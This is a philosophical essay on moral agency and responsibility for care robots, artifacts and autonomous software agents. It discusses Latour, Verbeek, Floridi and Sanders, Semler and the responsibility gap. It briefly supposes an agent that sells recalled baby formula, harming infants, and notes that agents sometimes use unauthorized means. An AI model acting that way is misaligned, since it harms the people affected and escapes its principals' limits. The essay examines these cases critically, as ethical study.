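Some roboticists try to make robots appear to reciprocate. In a project called Mutual Care, older adults used a robot that helped them and needed their help, and they came to believe that they and the robot supported each other. The researchers wanted to make people more willing to accept the robot. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe argues that such designs endanger the reciprocity that care between people depends on.

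She distinguishes reciprocity from responsiveness. A robot that brings a glass of water when asked is responding to a command. Reciprocity means giving something back to those who have done something for us. Between two people, it keeps care from being one-sided. In society, it means supporting the people who do care work, so that they are not worse off for doing it.

Van Wynsberghe argues that a robot can neither reciprocate nor deserve reciprocation, so it can only appear to do either by deceiving its users. Deceived users may feel that they owe the robot something. She cites a report that some owners of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, wanted to do something nice for it because it worked for them every day. Hospital staff might similarly come to feel that a delivery robot deserved a rest, and end up with more work themselves. Money and training that could have gone to human carers would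 also go to the robots. She concludes that people would become less able and less willing to give back to those who care for them.

The report about Roombas is evidence that a machine can inspire something like gratitude, but not that grateful owners do any less for their nurses or cleaners. As with Darling's conjecture about cruelty, researchers would have to measure the effect on how people treat one another. The point about money is stronger, but it has little to do with reciprocity. A care home that buys a robot instead of hiring a nurse has less to spend on nurses even if the robot looks too plain to inspire gratitude.

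Maartje de Graaf, who also researches robots, has argued that the deception should not matter if the user is satisfied with how the robot behaves, because people also play roles with one another and it is hard to separate appearance from reality in social life. Van Wynsberghe answers that the fact that people deceive one another does not justify building deception into machines. She would prefer engineers to design robots that help people care for each other, such as wearable frames that reduce the strain on nurses when they lift patients.

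Noddings, who did not have robots in mind, had already worried that people can become too busy "caring" for things to care about people. She also observes that devotion to things does not necessarily make people kind, since some Nazi commanders loved music and art. The conflict can be real for one person with limited time, since a parent who spends every evening polishing a car is not spending those evenings with the children. But much maintenance is also care for people. Mechanics who check a school bus's brakes are looking after the children who ride in it, even if they never meet them.

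Denis and Pontille hope their work will win recognition for maintainers as well as for maintenance. Colmellere objects that they treat all maintainers alike and so leave out social hierarchy. Much maintenance work is invisible because the people who do it have low status and increasingly insecure jobs. If van Wynsberghe is right that society owes something to those who care for its members, the same reasoning seems to apply to maintainers. Passengers who find their way by a clean metro sign benefit from the work of the person who cleaned it, and they can owe that person something without owing anything to the sign.

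## Whether tools share in moral agency

A metro sign changes where passengers walk, even though they may owe it nothing. Locks, alarms and speed bumps also change what people do, sometimes for the better. Some philosophers of technology conclude that such things are moral agents, or at least that moral agency isn't found in people alone. Their claim covers ordinary tools as well as robots and programs that act without step-by-step direction.

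The claim that tools share in moral agency looks plainly false on the usual meaning of "moral agent". Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, lists three features that philosophers normally associate with the term. Moral agents can reason about right and wrong and act on their conclusions, other people expect them to keep to moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do. A hammer has none of these features, so anyone who calls it a moral agent has to change what the term means.

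### Latour's speed bump and gun

The French anthropologist and philosopher Bruno Latour held that artifacts can be moral agents. Suppose a town wants drivers to stay below 30 miles per hour on a residential street. It can post a police officer to wave cars down, or it can build a speed bump. As Brey explains, Latour held that the officer and the bump carry the same "program of action": if a car uses this street, it goes no faster than 30. He called anything that carries such a program an "agent" or "actant", and he considered an artifact a moral agent if its program enforces a moral rule. He thought that people who complain of moral decay overlook how much of morality artifacts enforce.

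Latour thought that neither the speed bump nor the driver acts alone. He says that when he fastens his seat belt because a dashboard light flashes, he, the car, its engineers and the police together make him moral. In his view, the action belongs to the whole network, and saying that the driver did it only emphasizes one part.

According to Arzroomchilar and Novotný (2018), in *Verbeek on the Moral Agency of Artifacts*, Latour held that a gunman and the gun are both responsible for a killing, because neither could have carried it out without the other. The gun is certainly responsible in the way that ice on a road is responsible for a crash. But being necessary for an event is not enough to make something an agent of it, since the victim was also necessary for the killing.

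A defender of Latour can answer that a gun may change what a person wants to do, as well as what he can do. Someone who would otherwise have shouted or thrown a punch may come to want something worse with a gun in his hand. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek has developed this idea for artifacts in general.

### Verbeek on ultrasound

Verbeek calls his theory moral mediation. In his chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, a 2014 volume he edited with Peter Kroes, he argues that technologies help shape how their users perceive the world and act in it, and therefore help shape the users' moral decisions. His main example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy.

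The scan presents the fetus in terms of its health, for instance by showing the fold at the nape of its neck, so parents see the fetus as a possible patient. If abortion is available, they may see a congenital disease as suffering they could prevent, and expecting a child then involves choosing whether to have it. The birth of a child with Down's syndrome used to be a matter of fate, but parents who can have a scan now make a decision even if they refuse it.

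Verbeek stresses that nobody planned for ultrasound to change how people decide about abortion. Its developers did not originally have even medical diagnosis in mind. He infers that we cannot trace all of a technology's moral effects to what its designers or users intended. He also denies that the scan determines what parents do.

Verbeek starts from two conditions that philosophers often place on agency, intentionality and freedom. "Intentionality" can mean the ability to form intentions, which Verbeek agrees a scanner lacks. In phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, it means the mind's directedness towards something. A scanner helps direct the parents' attention, and the intentions they form depend on what they see. Verbeek concludes that intentionality is spread across people and technologies, and that technologies have "the nonhuman part".

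He thinks freedom requires a mind, so he does not say that scanners are free. But if freedom meant the absence of outside influence, people who live among technologies would not be free either. He therefore defines freedom as the ability to relate to whatever influences us. The parents are free if they can recognize how the scan frames their decision and respond critically. On this definition, he says, freedom belongs to people in their association with technologies.

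In *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, a 2012 symposium on his work introduced by Evan Selinger, Verbeek says that neither things nor human beings have moral agency in themselves, and that it results from their interaction. Unlike Latour, he does not want to treat people and things symmetrically. He keeps the distinction between them and rejects only the idea that they are radically separate.

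Verbeek finds a closer mixture of person and technology in a Dutch medical case. Doctors implanted an electrode in a man's brain to treat his Parkinson's disease. His symptoms improved, but he lost his inhibitions, had affairs, spent too much, and did not realize he had changed until the doctors switched the device off. With it off, he was bedridden, and he chose to enter a psychiatric hospital, where he could have it on and be protected from himself. Verbeek describes the man's intentions while the device was on as the product of something half human and half technological.

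It does seem unfair to blame the man fully for what he did under stimulation. But we would say the same if a drug had changed him, without supposing that the drug shared his intentions. The case shows that a technology can reduce a person's responsibility without becoming responsible itself.

### Peterson and Spahn's reply

Peterson and Spahn (2010), in *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, reconstruct an argument from Verbeek's earlier writings:

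1. Artifacts actively help to shape people's existence.
2. Humans and technologies no longer exist separately.
3. Technologies have intentionality.
4. So moral agency is distributed over humans and artifacts.

Peterson and Spahn reject all three premises. Verbeek had supported the first with examples such as the revolving door, which was meant to keep out the wind but also kept out people in wheelchairs. Peterson and Spahn agree that technologies affect people in important and often unforeseen ways, but deny that this makes the technologies active. In their view, the active party is the designer or inventor who decides to make or sell the thing. Ultrasound does not fit this view neatly, because no designer decided that it should change how people think about abortion. But an unintended effect may have no agent behind it, so this is not a reason to count the scanner as an agent.

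Taken literally, the second premise is false, since a solar-powered satellite could go on working for decades after the last human died. Counting people's knowledge of how a technology works as part of the technology doesn't help, because people also have knowledge of Saturn, and nobody thinks that we and Saturn are inseparable. Peterson and Spahn think the most promising reading is that technology blurs the line between the subject who perceives and acts and the object perceived. The scan, for instance, changes what parents take a fetus to be. Peterson and Spahn reply that this confuses how people come to hold a belief with whether the belief is justified. What the Pope says also influences people's moral beliefs, but he and they still exist separately.

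This is a good answer to the claim about separate existence, but the scan changes more than beliefs. Parents who can find out whether their child will have a serious disease face a decision that earlier parents did not, whatever anyone believes about fetuses. The scan has changed their moral situation, even though they and the scanner remain separate.

For the third premise, Verbeek borrowed an example from the American philosopher Don Ihde. A fountain pen is slow, so it encourages a writer to think a sentence through, while a word processor encourages rewriting. Verbeek counted this influence as a kind of intentionality. Peterson and Spahn answer that a footpath through an Alpine valley also encourages people to go one way, but no one concludes that it performs intentional actions. In Selinger's symposium, Peterson makes the same point about the Matterhorn, which gives climbers experiences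 they could not have elsewhere. Verbeek's definition of intentionality does not mention how a thing came to exist, so it leaves out an obvious difference, which is that people made the pen on purpose.

Peterson and Spahn conclude that artifacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value. Under what they call the Weak Neutrality Thesis, artifacts are never moral agents and never morally responsible for their effects, but they can affect whether an action is right. For example, if a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase, it matters a great deal whether there is an atomic bomb inside.

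### Verbeek's answer

Verbeek thinks that critics like these are attacking a view that hardly anybody holds. For example, the philosophers Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers objected that his position would require us to blame a murderer's pistol as well as the murderer, though we do not punish pistols. He answers that recognizing how a pistol shapes an action does not imply that anyone could blame it. In his view, people can take responsibility for what they do with technology, and do so better if they understand its influence.

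This is a fair reply to the charge about prisons, but it makes the claim about agency harder to understand. Verbeek says that when someone is shot, agency lies in the person and the gun together, and that this does not reduce the importance of human responsibility. Peterson suspects that Verbeek needs two agents for one act, the gunman and the gunman-with-gun. Verbeek denies this and says only that a person can act under the influence of technology and still take responsibility, which Peterson and Spahn could accept.

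Ibo van de Poel, who is more sympathetic to Verbeek, also doubts that agency is the right idea to revise. He points out in the symposium that agency is closely tied to responsibility, which Verbeek does not want to ascribe to artifacts. Even if a person and a tool together had agency, the tool itself might have none, just as a person's leg cannot think although the person can. Van de Poel adds that laws and social structures matter morally and shape behaviour without being moral agents, and that technologies could be important in the same way.

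Verbeek might do better to compare the gunman and his gun with a group. Korsgaard thinks a political state can be an agent if it has its own way of making and carrying out decisions. But the gunman and his gun have no procedure for reaching decisions apart from the gunman's own thinking. The gun may influence his thinking, but it does not take part in it, so there is no reason to count the two together as a further agent.

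### Pitt on where the values are

Costa and Andrade (2024) call the question whether artifacts are value-neutral one of the most enduring in the philosophy of technology. In Kroes and Verbeek's volume, Joseph Pitt also denies that artifacts can contain moral values, even if they are not agents. He takes his title from a National Rifle Association bumper sticker, "Guns don't kill, people kill". He grants that people rarely kill with their bare hands, but holds that people do the killing, whether they use guns, knives or poison. If a car's brakes fail and it hits a child, he blames the driver who neglected them, or whoever made, fitted or inspected them.

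For Pitt, a value is someone's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates that person to act. Since only people endorse anything, he thinks artifacts have no values of their own. He discusses Langdon Winner's claim that the New York official Robert Moses had overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses, to keep poor people and racial minorities away from the beaches. The history is disputed, but Pitt asks where Moses's values would be even if Winner's claim were true, since the drawings show only a number for the height and the structure consists of bricks, stones and pavement. He adds that so many people with their own values make decisions about an artifact that we could not single out one value as the artifact's.

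Neither argument is convincing. We can't point to a hammer's purpose in its steel or handle either, but it is still for driving nails. The number of contributors is no obstacle, because we can say that a statute was designed to stop some citizens from voting even if the many legislators who voted for it had different reasons. If Moses chose the height in order to exclude people, that purpose explains why the overpasses are low, and we can say so without implying that concrete can be prejudiced.

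Pitt is more convincing about blame. If Winner's story is true, the blame belongs to Moses and those who knowingly helped him. Pitt's brake example omits the possibility that the brakes failed even though everyone had taken proper care. But then nobody would be to blame, and it would still make no sense to blame the brakes.

### Artifacts that change people's options

Illies and Meijers reject both Verbeek's view and the claim that artifacts are merely neutral means. According to Peterson and Spahn, Illies and Meijers's central idea is the "action scheme", the set of actions open to a person or group in a situation, together with how attractive each action is. A mobile phone adds ways of communicating to this set. Because nobody has a duty to do the impossible, a new possibility can create a new duty. A traveller who once had no way to reach her worried parents may now have a duty to call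 them.

The same idea applies to Latour's and Verbeek's examples. A speed bump leaves drivers able to speed but makes it less attractive. An ultrasound scan gives parents the chance to prepare for a disabled child or to end the pregnancy. It also removes the option of waiting for the birth without having decided to.

Illies and Meijers go further and suggest that, other things being equal, it may be better for people to have more options. They also say that a situation is morally better if it lets people do something good that they otherwise could not. Peterson and Spahn reply that inventing a second, crueller poison gas would have given the Nazis more options without improving anything. They also imagine a source of safe, clean energy that we know nobody will ever use, and deny that inventing it makes the world better. In their view, only actions can be morally good or bad, not sets of possible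 actions.

These examples undermine the claim that options improve a situation by themselves, but not the claim that artifacts change what people ought to do. If we had clean energy and ignored it, others could reasonably criticize us but not our ancestors, who had no such choice.

Peterson and Spahn also object that storms and volcanoes change people's options as much as boats do. This is true, but Illies and Meijers want to explain the responsibilities of engineers, who decide which options to create. For that purpose, boats differ from storms because people design boats.

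### Brey's moral factors

Brey agrees with Latour that a police officer and a speed bump can enforce the same rule, but he thinks calling both agents hides how they differ. We can argue with the officer, appeal to her conscience or reproach her, but we can only rebuild or remove the bump.

Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson had tried to narrow this gap by arguing that a speed bump, unlike a pothole, is directed at cars, because its designer meant it to slow them down, and that it therefore has intentional states. Brey replies that the designers and traffic controllers intend the speed bump to slow cars, while the speed bump itself intends nothing. Powers and Johnson themselves hold people, above all its designers, responsible for what an artifact does.

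Brey instead calls anything that helps determine a moral outcome, or how somebody behaves, a "moral factor". People, artifacts and natural objects can all be moral factors. A factor is positive or negative depending on whether it supports some moral principle, and intentional or accidental depending on whether anyone meant it to have that effect. For the principle that people should drive safely, a speed bump is a positive, intentional factor. A pothole that makes drivers slow down is positive but accidental, and oil that somebody pours on the road to cause a crash is negative and intentional.

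He wants philosophers to study whole arrangements of such factors, which he calls structural ethics. Whether a system of surveillance cameras respects privacy, for example, depends on its software, the conduct of its operators, the rules they work under and who can enter the room where they watch the screens. The aim is to find out which of these to change. Responsibility still belongs only to people, and structural ethics adds to the ordinary ethics of individual conduct without replacing it.

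These categories fit ultrasound well. The scan began as an accidental factor in decisions about abortion, and became an intentional one when clinics began using it to look for congenital conditions. Brey can therefore describe what Verbeek noticed without claiming that the scanner shares in moral agency. But "moral factor" is a very broad term, which covers the weather as well as a gun, so the useful distinctions are the ones he draws between kinds of factor.

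### Van de Poel and Kroes on embodied values

In another chapter of the 2014 volume, van de Poel and Kroes defend the view that designers can build moral values into artifacts. They accept that an artifact's physical properties alone could not give it moral value, since those properties alone don't make it an artifact. But it also has a function, which depends on what its designers intended.

One of Van de Poel and Kroes's examples is a sea dike, whose function is to stop the land behind it from flooding. Engineers design it to meet safety standards, some set by law. The safety of the people who live there is a final value, one that matters for its own sake. Van de Poel and Kroes argue that achieving safety is therefore part of what a dike is for. A knife, by contrast, is for cutting, which can serve almost any purpose.

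One account distinguishes the value that designers intend, the value that the artifact embodies and the value that people realize by using it. If engineers miscalculate and build a dike that will collapse in the first storm, they intended safety, but the dike does not embody it. A sound dike around an abandoned village does embody safety, but no one is there to realize it.

Peterson and Spahn could answer that a dike has only instrumental value, because it matters as a means of protecting people. The dike example doesn't rule this out, since it shows that a final value can be part of an artifact's function, but not that the dike is valuable for its own sake. The example is still a good reply to Pitt, because it explains how an artifact can embody a value without endorsing anything. Embodying a value does not make the dike an agent, and van de Poel and Kroes don't say that it does.

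### The word "agent", blame and design

Verbeek says that a scanner shares in moral agency, but he does not claim that it can reason, choose freely or deserve blame. Peterson and Spahn call it a neutral tool, but accept that such tools change how people live, often in ways nobody foresaw. To this extent they disagree about a word, though the choice of word may have consequences. Brey fears that calling screwdrivers agents will make us pay less attention to what is special about people. Verbeek fears that we will overlook how technology affects people's decisions if we treat morality as belonging only to people. Neither philosopher offers evidence for his prediction about how word choice would affect people's thinking.

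A more substantial question is how far an artifact's influence excuses the person who acts under it. The man with the brain implant has a good excuse because he could not recognize what the device was doing to him. Someone who shoots a neighbour in a quarrel generally has no such excuse, even if he would only have shouted without a gun in the house. The two men differ in how much control they had over their actions, and we can judge that without deciding whether implants or guns are agents.

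The slogan about guns is persuasive because it is right about blame, and people then take it to settle whether guns should be easy to get. The National Rifle Association used it in a campaign for the right to own guns, a question Pitt sets aside. We should blame a person for every murder, but if having a gun makes killing easier or more tempting, that is still a reason to restrict who may have one or to change how guns are made. Research is needed to find out how many lives such measures would save.

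Designers cannot foresee every effect of what they make. Peterson and Spahn mention that the telephone was originally meant for people who were hard of hearing. Ihde doubts, for similar reasons, that designers can reliably build good moral effects into technology. Verbeek concedes that prediction is uncertain, but thinks designers have a duty to make an educated guess. The developers of ultrasound could hardly have guessed that it would change decisions about abortion, so blaming them for not preparing for it would be unfair. Hospitals that offer the scan today know what it can lead to, and they can tell parents beforehand what it may reveal and that they are free to refuse it.

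## Whether an autonomous machine can be a moral agent

A scanner or a speed bump influences what people do, but people still perform the actions. A shopkeeper's software agent acts without anyone directing each step. Suppose it buys baby formula at half the usual price and lists it on the shop's website, although the manufacturer has recalled that batch because of contamination. Several babies fall ill. The shopkeeper never saw the order, and the agent's developers had never heard of the formula. The agent itself may therefore seem to have done something wrong.

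### Floridi and Sanders on agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue that a program can be a moral agent even if it has no free will, mental states or responsibility. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction" at which we describe it, which is the set of features an observer records. For example, an owner, a mechanic and an insurer record different features of the same car, and all of them can be right.

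At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without a direct stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which its state changes.

One of their examples is Menace, a device that learns to play noughts and crosses. The computer scientist Donald Michie built it from matchboxes and described it in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. After each game, the operator removes the beads Menace played if it lost, doubles them if it drew and quadruples them if it won, and after enough games Menace stops losing.

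| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The moves in a single game | Yes | Yes | No |
| The moves and results of many games | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many games and the contents of the boxes | Yes | Yes | No |

A single game is too short to show any learning. Over many games, Menace visibly changes how it plays, so at that level it is an agent. Someone who can also see the beads will notice that the rule for choosing a move has stayed the same and only the contents of the boxes have changed, so at that level Menace is not an agent.

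Floridi and Sanders think the middle level suits most modern software, because users cannot inspect the code. This reason needs updating for the software agents of 2026, because developers can inspect every number in a large language model but can rarely tell from the numbers what the program will do. However, those numbers usually stay fixed while people use the program, which adapts mainly when it keeps notes or its developers retrain it. So whether the shopkeeper's agent is adaptable depends on how long we watch it and whether we count its notes as part of its rules.

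Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions about her and learn from earlier treatments. H kills her and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer cannot tell which from the record. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents. People then decide how well such an agent must perform to count as good. For example, an email filter might count as good if it misdirects no more than an agreed percentage of messages.

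The hospital example shows only that H and W are alike in the features recorded. Floridi and Sanders accept that some levels suit a purpose better than others. Their own level may be good enough for finding which part of a hospital's system to repair, but to decide whom to blame for the patient's death, we have to ask about intentions and understanding, which it leaves out.

### Accountability without responsibility

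Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, but they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, but responsible only if it also had the right mental states. Oedipus was accountable for killing his father but not responsible, because he had tried to avoid it. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good action when it finds a lost walker, although the search is a game to the dog. Parents judge what small children do before the children are responsible for anything.

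This distinction is meant to solve a practical problem. Large teams write software, combine it with components from elsewhere and revise it for years, and some programs are written by other programs. When such software causes harm, we may never find a human being who was the source. Floridi and Sanders would let us identify the program as the source instead.

Critics can reply that this sense of accountability leaves out what matters in blame. In ordinary speech, others can ask an accountable person for an explanation, and she can see that she owes them one. Blame is addressed to somebody who can recognize the wrong, regret it and try to make amends, none of which the email filter can do.

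The examples do not help much. Oedipus could do all of it, which is why his story is tragic, and he is an ordinary moral agent with an excuse. Parents tell a toddler not to bite partly because she will one day understand why. The dog is the closest parallel to a program, but calling it the source of a good action seems to add nothing to saying that it saved someone's life. Floridi and Sanders even compare re-engineering a harmful program to building higher banks along a river that floods. They don't count the river as an agent, because it does not learn, but do not explain why the ability to learn should turn a misfortune into an evil action.

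### Johnson and Himma on the standard view

Deborah Johnson influentially defended the opposing view in 2006. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) sets out her conditions for moral agency. A moral agent has beliefs, desires and intentions of its own that give it a reason to act, these states cause its body to do something, and what it does has a morally important effect. Johnson held that computers have no such states, so their behavior never counts as action.

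Johnson thought computers differ morally from boulders because people make and use programs on purpose. The designers' intentions shape how a program behaves, and the user's intentions set it to work. She therefore called computer systems moral entities but not moral agents, and wanted moral evaluation to cover the designer, the artifact and the user together. In the case of the baby formula, we would ask why the developers included no check for recalls, how the program ranks suppliers, and why the shopkeeper let it sell food that nobody had looked at. These questions are useful even if we don't decide whether the program has a mind.

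Johnson's arguments that computers could never be agents are weaker. She says that computers will always be products of human decisions, however independently they behave. Thomas Powers has pointed out that the same is true of children. Johnson also says that morality makes sense only because human behaviour has a "mysterious", non-deterministic aspect. But if being undetermined were enough for freedom, drawing beads at random would make Menace free. Freedom must require something else, such as the ability to act on reasons, and Johnson would need a further argument to show that no machine could do that.

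Johnson's claim that computers have no beliefs or desires was easier to accept in 2006, when most programs followed steps that somebody had written out. The software agents of 2026 divide a task into stages, change their plans when they learn something new, and explain their choices in plain language. When people behave this way, we explain it by their beliefs and desires. This doesn't prove that software agents have beliefs or desires, and Johnson's claim was about all computers, not only those of 2006. But people who agree with her can no longer support the claim by saying that computers seem mechanical.

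Kenneth Himma (2009) sets a more demanding standard for moral thinking in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. He allows that a manufactured object could be an agent if it met the criteria for agency, but to be a moral agent, it would also have to choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules and apply them correctly in clear cases. Programs could hardly discuss a moral rule in 2009, but those of 2026 usually give the expected answer when asked whether a shop may sell contaminated food. Any dispute about whether they meet the condition on moral rules is therefore now about what it takes to understand the answer. Himma argues that all these capacities presuppose consciousness, but he doesn't rule out artificial moral agents, because he thinks a sufficiently sophisticated machine might be conscious.

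### The consciousness condition

Consciousness in this debate is broader than sentience, because it includes experiences that feel neither good nor bad, such as seeing a square. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent does not need to be conscious at all. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, she uses a demanding standard, under which a moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She examines four capacities that this standard requires.

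An agent must be able to act intentionally, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Many of these don't feel like anything in particular. For example, someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

To be a moral agent, a machine must have moral concepts. Raffaele Rodogno argues that nobody can fully grasp "morally wrong" without moral emotions. He compares someone who lacks these emotions to a blind person who uses a device to identify colours but cannot grasp how they affect people's moods. Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people feel calm. Similarly, an entity that has never felt pain could know what causes it, that people in pain want it to stop, and that inflicting pain is bad.

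To be a moral agent, an autonomous machine must respond to moral reasons. Semler imagines a man who would injure a bystander if he took the shortest way home. The man responds to a moral reason if he counts the injury against that route, takes a longer one because of it, and would have decided differently if the facts had been different. Responding to reasons in this way does not seem to require feeling.

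Lastly, the machine must understand morality. Semler borrows Alison Hills's account of moral understanding, which describes it as a set of reasoning abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation, give one in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about a similar case.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who called algorithms "moral zombies" in 2021, objects that an agent must have some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it has not felt every kind of pain. Semler answers that a person can understand disloyalty before any friend has betrayed him, and that we know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer although we can't imagine its suffering. But Semler admits that everyone in these examples has suffered in some way, and says her view is partly speculative because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her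 opponents to explain why merely knowing that pain is bad would not be enough.

They could answer that such an agent would have to take other people's word that pain is bad. Anyone who has burned her hand has her own grounds for thinking so, but a program that learned it from texts might have learned the opposite from different texts. This is a weakness, but it does not rule out the program being responsible, because people also take many moral beliefs on trust and are responsible for acting on them.

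Motivation is a harder problem for Semler. Véliz says that imagining the pleasure or pain we might cause moves us to act well. Semler replies that an agent without consciousness could still want others to be well off. That is possible only if a state that merely steers behaviour counts as a desire, and the same question arises about welfare without feeling. Semler also accepts that her argument will not persuade those who think moral responsibility is mainly a matter of emotions such as resentment and guilt.

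Even if she is right, the software agents of 2026 may not be moral agents. Michael and Susan Anderson suggested in 2007 that a machine only has to do the right thing and justify it by an acceptable principle. That was a high standard for machines then, but a language model can now produce a justification for almost anything. The shopkeeper's agent might write a sensible paragraph about food safety and still buy the recalled formula. To find out whether it responds to moral reasons, we would have to vary the facts and see whether its purchases changed as well as its explanations.

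### Agents that nobody can wrong

Steve Torrance discussed a different route from sentience to agency in 2008. He set out what he called the organic view, which he wanted people to take seriously but did not claim was correct. It can be put as follows:

1. A moral agent needs "empathic rationality", a kind of reasoning that takes in what others feel.
2. Only a sentient being can reason in this way.
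3. Sentience requires the kind of self-organization and self-maintenance found in living things.
4. Computers do not organize and maintain themselves like that.
5. So computers are unlikely to be moral agents, and because they lack sentience they are not moral patients either.

The third step concerns a thing's biology rather than who made it, so the view need not exclude every artifact. A descendant of the xenobot might qualify. The fourth step still holds despite the progress since 2008. A software agent can restart itself after a crash, but it doesn't build or power the computers it runs on.

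Psychopaths provide some evidence for the second step. Elisa Aaltola argues that they are good at working out what other people feel but share little of it, and that moral agency therefore depends on sharing feelings. Semler gives two other explanations. Psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally. We can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right. The evidence also comes from people who have feelings of their own, so it is a weak guide to an agent that has none.

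Fabio Tollon criticizes the organic view in *The Artificial View*. He objects that we tend to ascribe sentience to beings that resemble us, and that sentience is too unclear a concept, and too hard to detect, to be the basis for moral patiency. He suggests looking for a basis that does not depend on inner states. His warning about resemblance is a good reason to be careful with evidence of sentience, but sentience can matter morally even if we are bad at detecting it.

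Tollon also points out that the organic view presupposes that only moral patients can be moral agents. Floridi and Sanders nearly agree. They say that an agent that was not a patient would have to be something like Aristotle's God, who affects the world but cannot be affected by it. This confuses being affected with being wronged. Anyone with the right password can alter or delete the shopkeeper's agent, but it may still be impossible to wrong it. (For Floridi the problem does not arise, since he thinks that everything is a moral patient.)

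Semler notes that if patients must be conscious and agents need not be, there could be agents that are not patients. We would owe such an agent nothing, even though it would owe us honesty. This contradicts the Kantian assumption that every agent is a patient. On DeGrazia's account, lying to the agent about the purpose of its work would not wrong it, because it has no interests. A Kantian can reply that deceiving someone may wrong her even if it does her no harm, and that the same would be true of an agent without feelings. Whether there can be an agent that nobody can wrong therefore depends on whether a being must have interests to be wronged.

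### Blaming something that does not mind

Floridi and Sanders propose three degrees of censure for artificial agents: monitoring and modifying them, disconnecting them from the network, and deleting them without a backup. Antivirus software treats infected files in much the same way. These measures may protect people, but they are not punishments if punishment has to be unwelcome to the one who receives it.

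Menace shows that a penalty can change what a machine does without being felt. When the operator takes out a bead after a lost game, he makes the losing move less likely, as a fine makes speeding less likely, but nobody minds losing the bead. Coeckelbergh has suggested giving machines artificial versions of emotions such as guilt. A signal that made a harmful choice less likely next time would have one of guilt's effects. But the parents of the sick babies probably want more than for the developers to fix the program. They also want somebody to take in what happened to their children. The program could send them a well-written apology, but it could not regret the harm if it feels nothing.

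Some kinds of blame could apply to an agent without consciousness. Semler thinks that such an agent could deserve praise for helping a stranger, even though praise meant to make it happy would be out of place. By the same reasoning, the agent could act wrongly, and people could demand that it do better. If blame is the judgement that an agent acted wrongly together with this demand, we could blame an agent that understood the demand and changed because of it. We could not blame it if blame includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, because an agent without consciousness cannot suffer.

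### The responsibility gap

Accounts of moral responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He reasoned that we cannot fairly hold makers and operators responsible for machine behavior they cannot predict, and that we cannot hold the machines responsible either.

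Sparrow applied this worry to weapons in a 2007 paper, *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The programmers may have warned that the system could make mistakes, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control it. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be punished, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

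The simplest reply is that people are responsible for the risks they take. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park is to blame when it bites, even though she did not know whom it would bite. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argue that a program that rewrites itself could not become so independent that its designer is no longer responsible for it, since the designer's constraints still do much to determine how it changes.

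Matthias and Sparrow wrote about a degree of autonomy that machines had barely reached. Software agents in 2026 can work for hours without supervision and sometimes use means that nobody authorized, so Matthias was right that makers cannot predict each action. But makers can test an agent, record what it does, limit what it may buy, and learn what kinds of mistakes to expect. Anyone who builds a program to find low prices should foresee that some goods are cheap because something is wrong with them. If the developers included no check for recalls, they were careless, so there is no responsibility gap.

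A responsibility gap remains if everyone took reasonable care and an autonomous machine still caused harm that no one could have foreseen. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that somebody agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Behdadi and Munthe object that if blame must be deserved, nobody can deserve it merely by volunteering. A mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime. Their objection depends, however, on the machine being a moral agent, as the son is. If it is not, the volunteer is not taking on anyone else's blame. She is making a promise, for instance to supervise the machine and compensate its victims, and she deserves blame if she breaks that promise.

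Compensation does not require blame. Gaius reports that the owner of a slave who had committed theft had to pay for the loss or hand the slave over to the victim, even if the owner had known nothing about it. A modern law could likewise make the shopkeeper or the developers pay for the babies' treatment. This would help the families, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted someone to be responsible for the deaths themselves.

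Other writers, including Coeckelbergh and Bernd Stahl, have considered holding machines responsible because it would serve a social purpose, whether or not they deserve it. This seems to serve no purpose in the case of the formula. Blaming the agent would make it behave no better than correcting it would, and would give its developers an excuse.

### Asking about practices instead

Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about artificial moral agency has reached a dead end. Johnson and Floridi seem to disagree about whether machines can be moral agents because they mean different things by the term. Even people who agree on a meaning may not know what to do about an actual machine. Behdadi and Munthe therefore recommend asking how far machines should take part in practices whose participants we normally treat as responsible, instead of asking what moral agency requires and whether machines have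 it.

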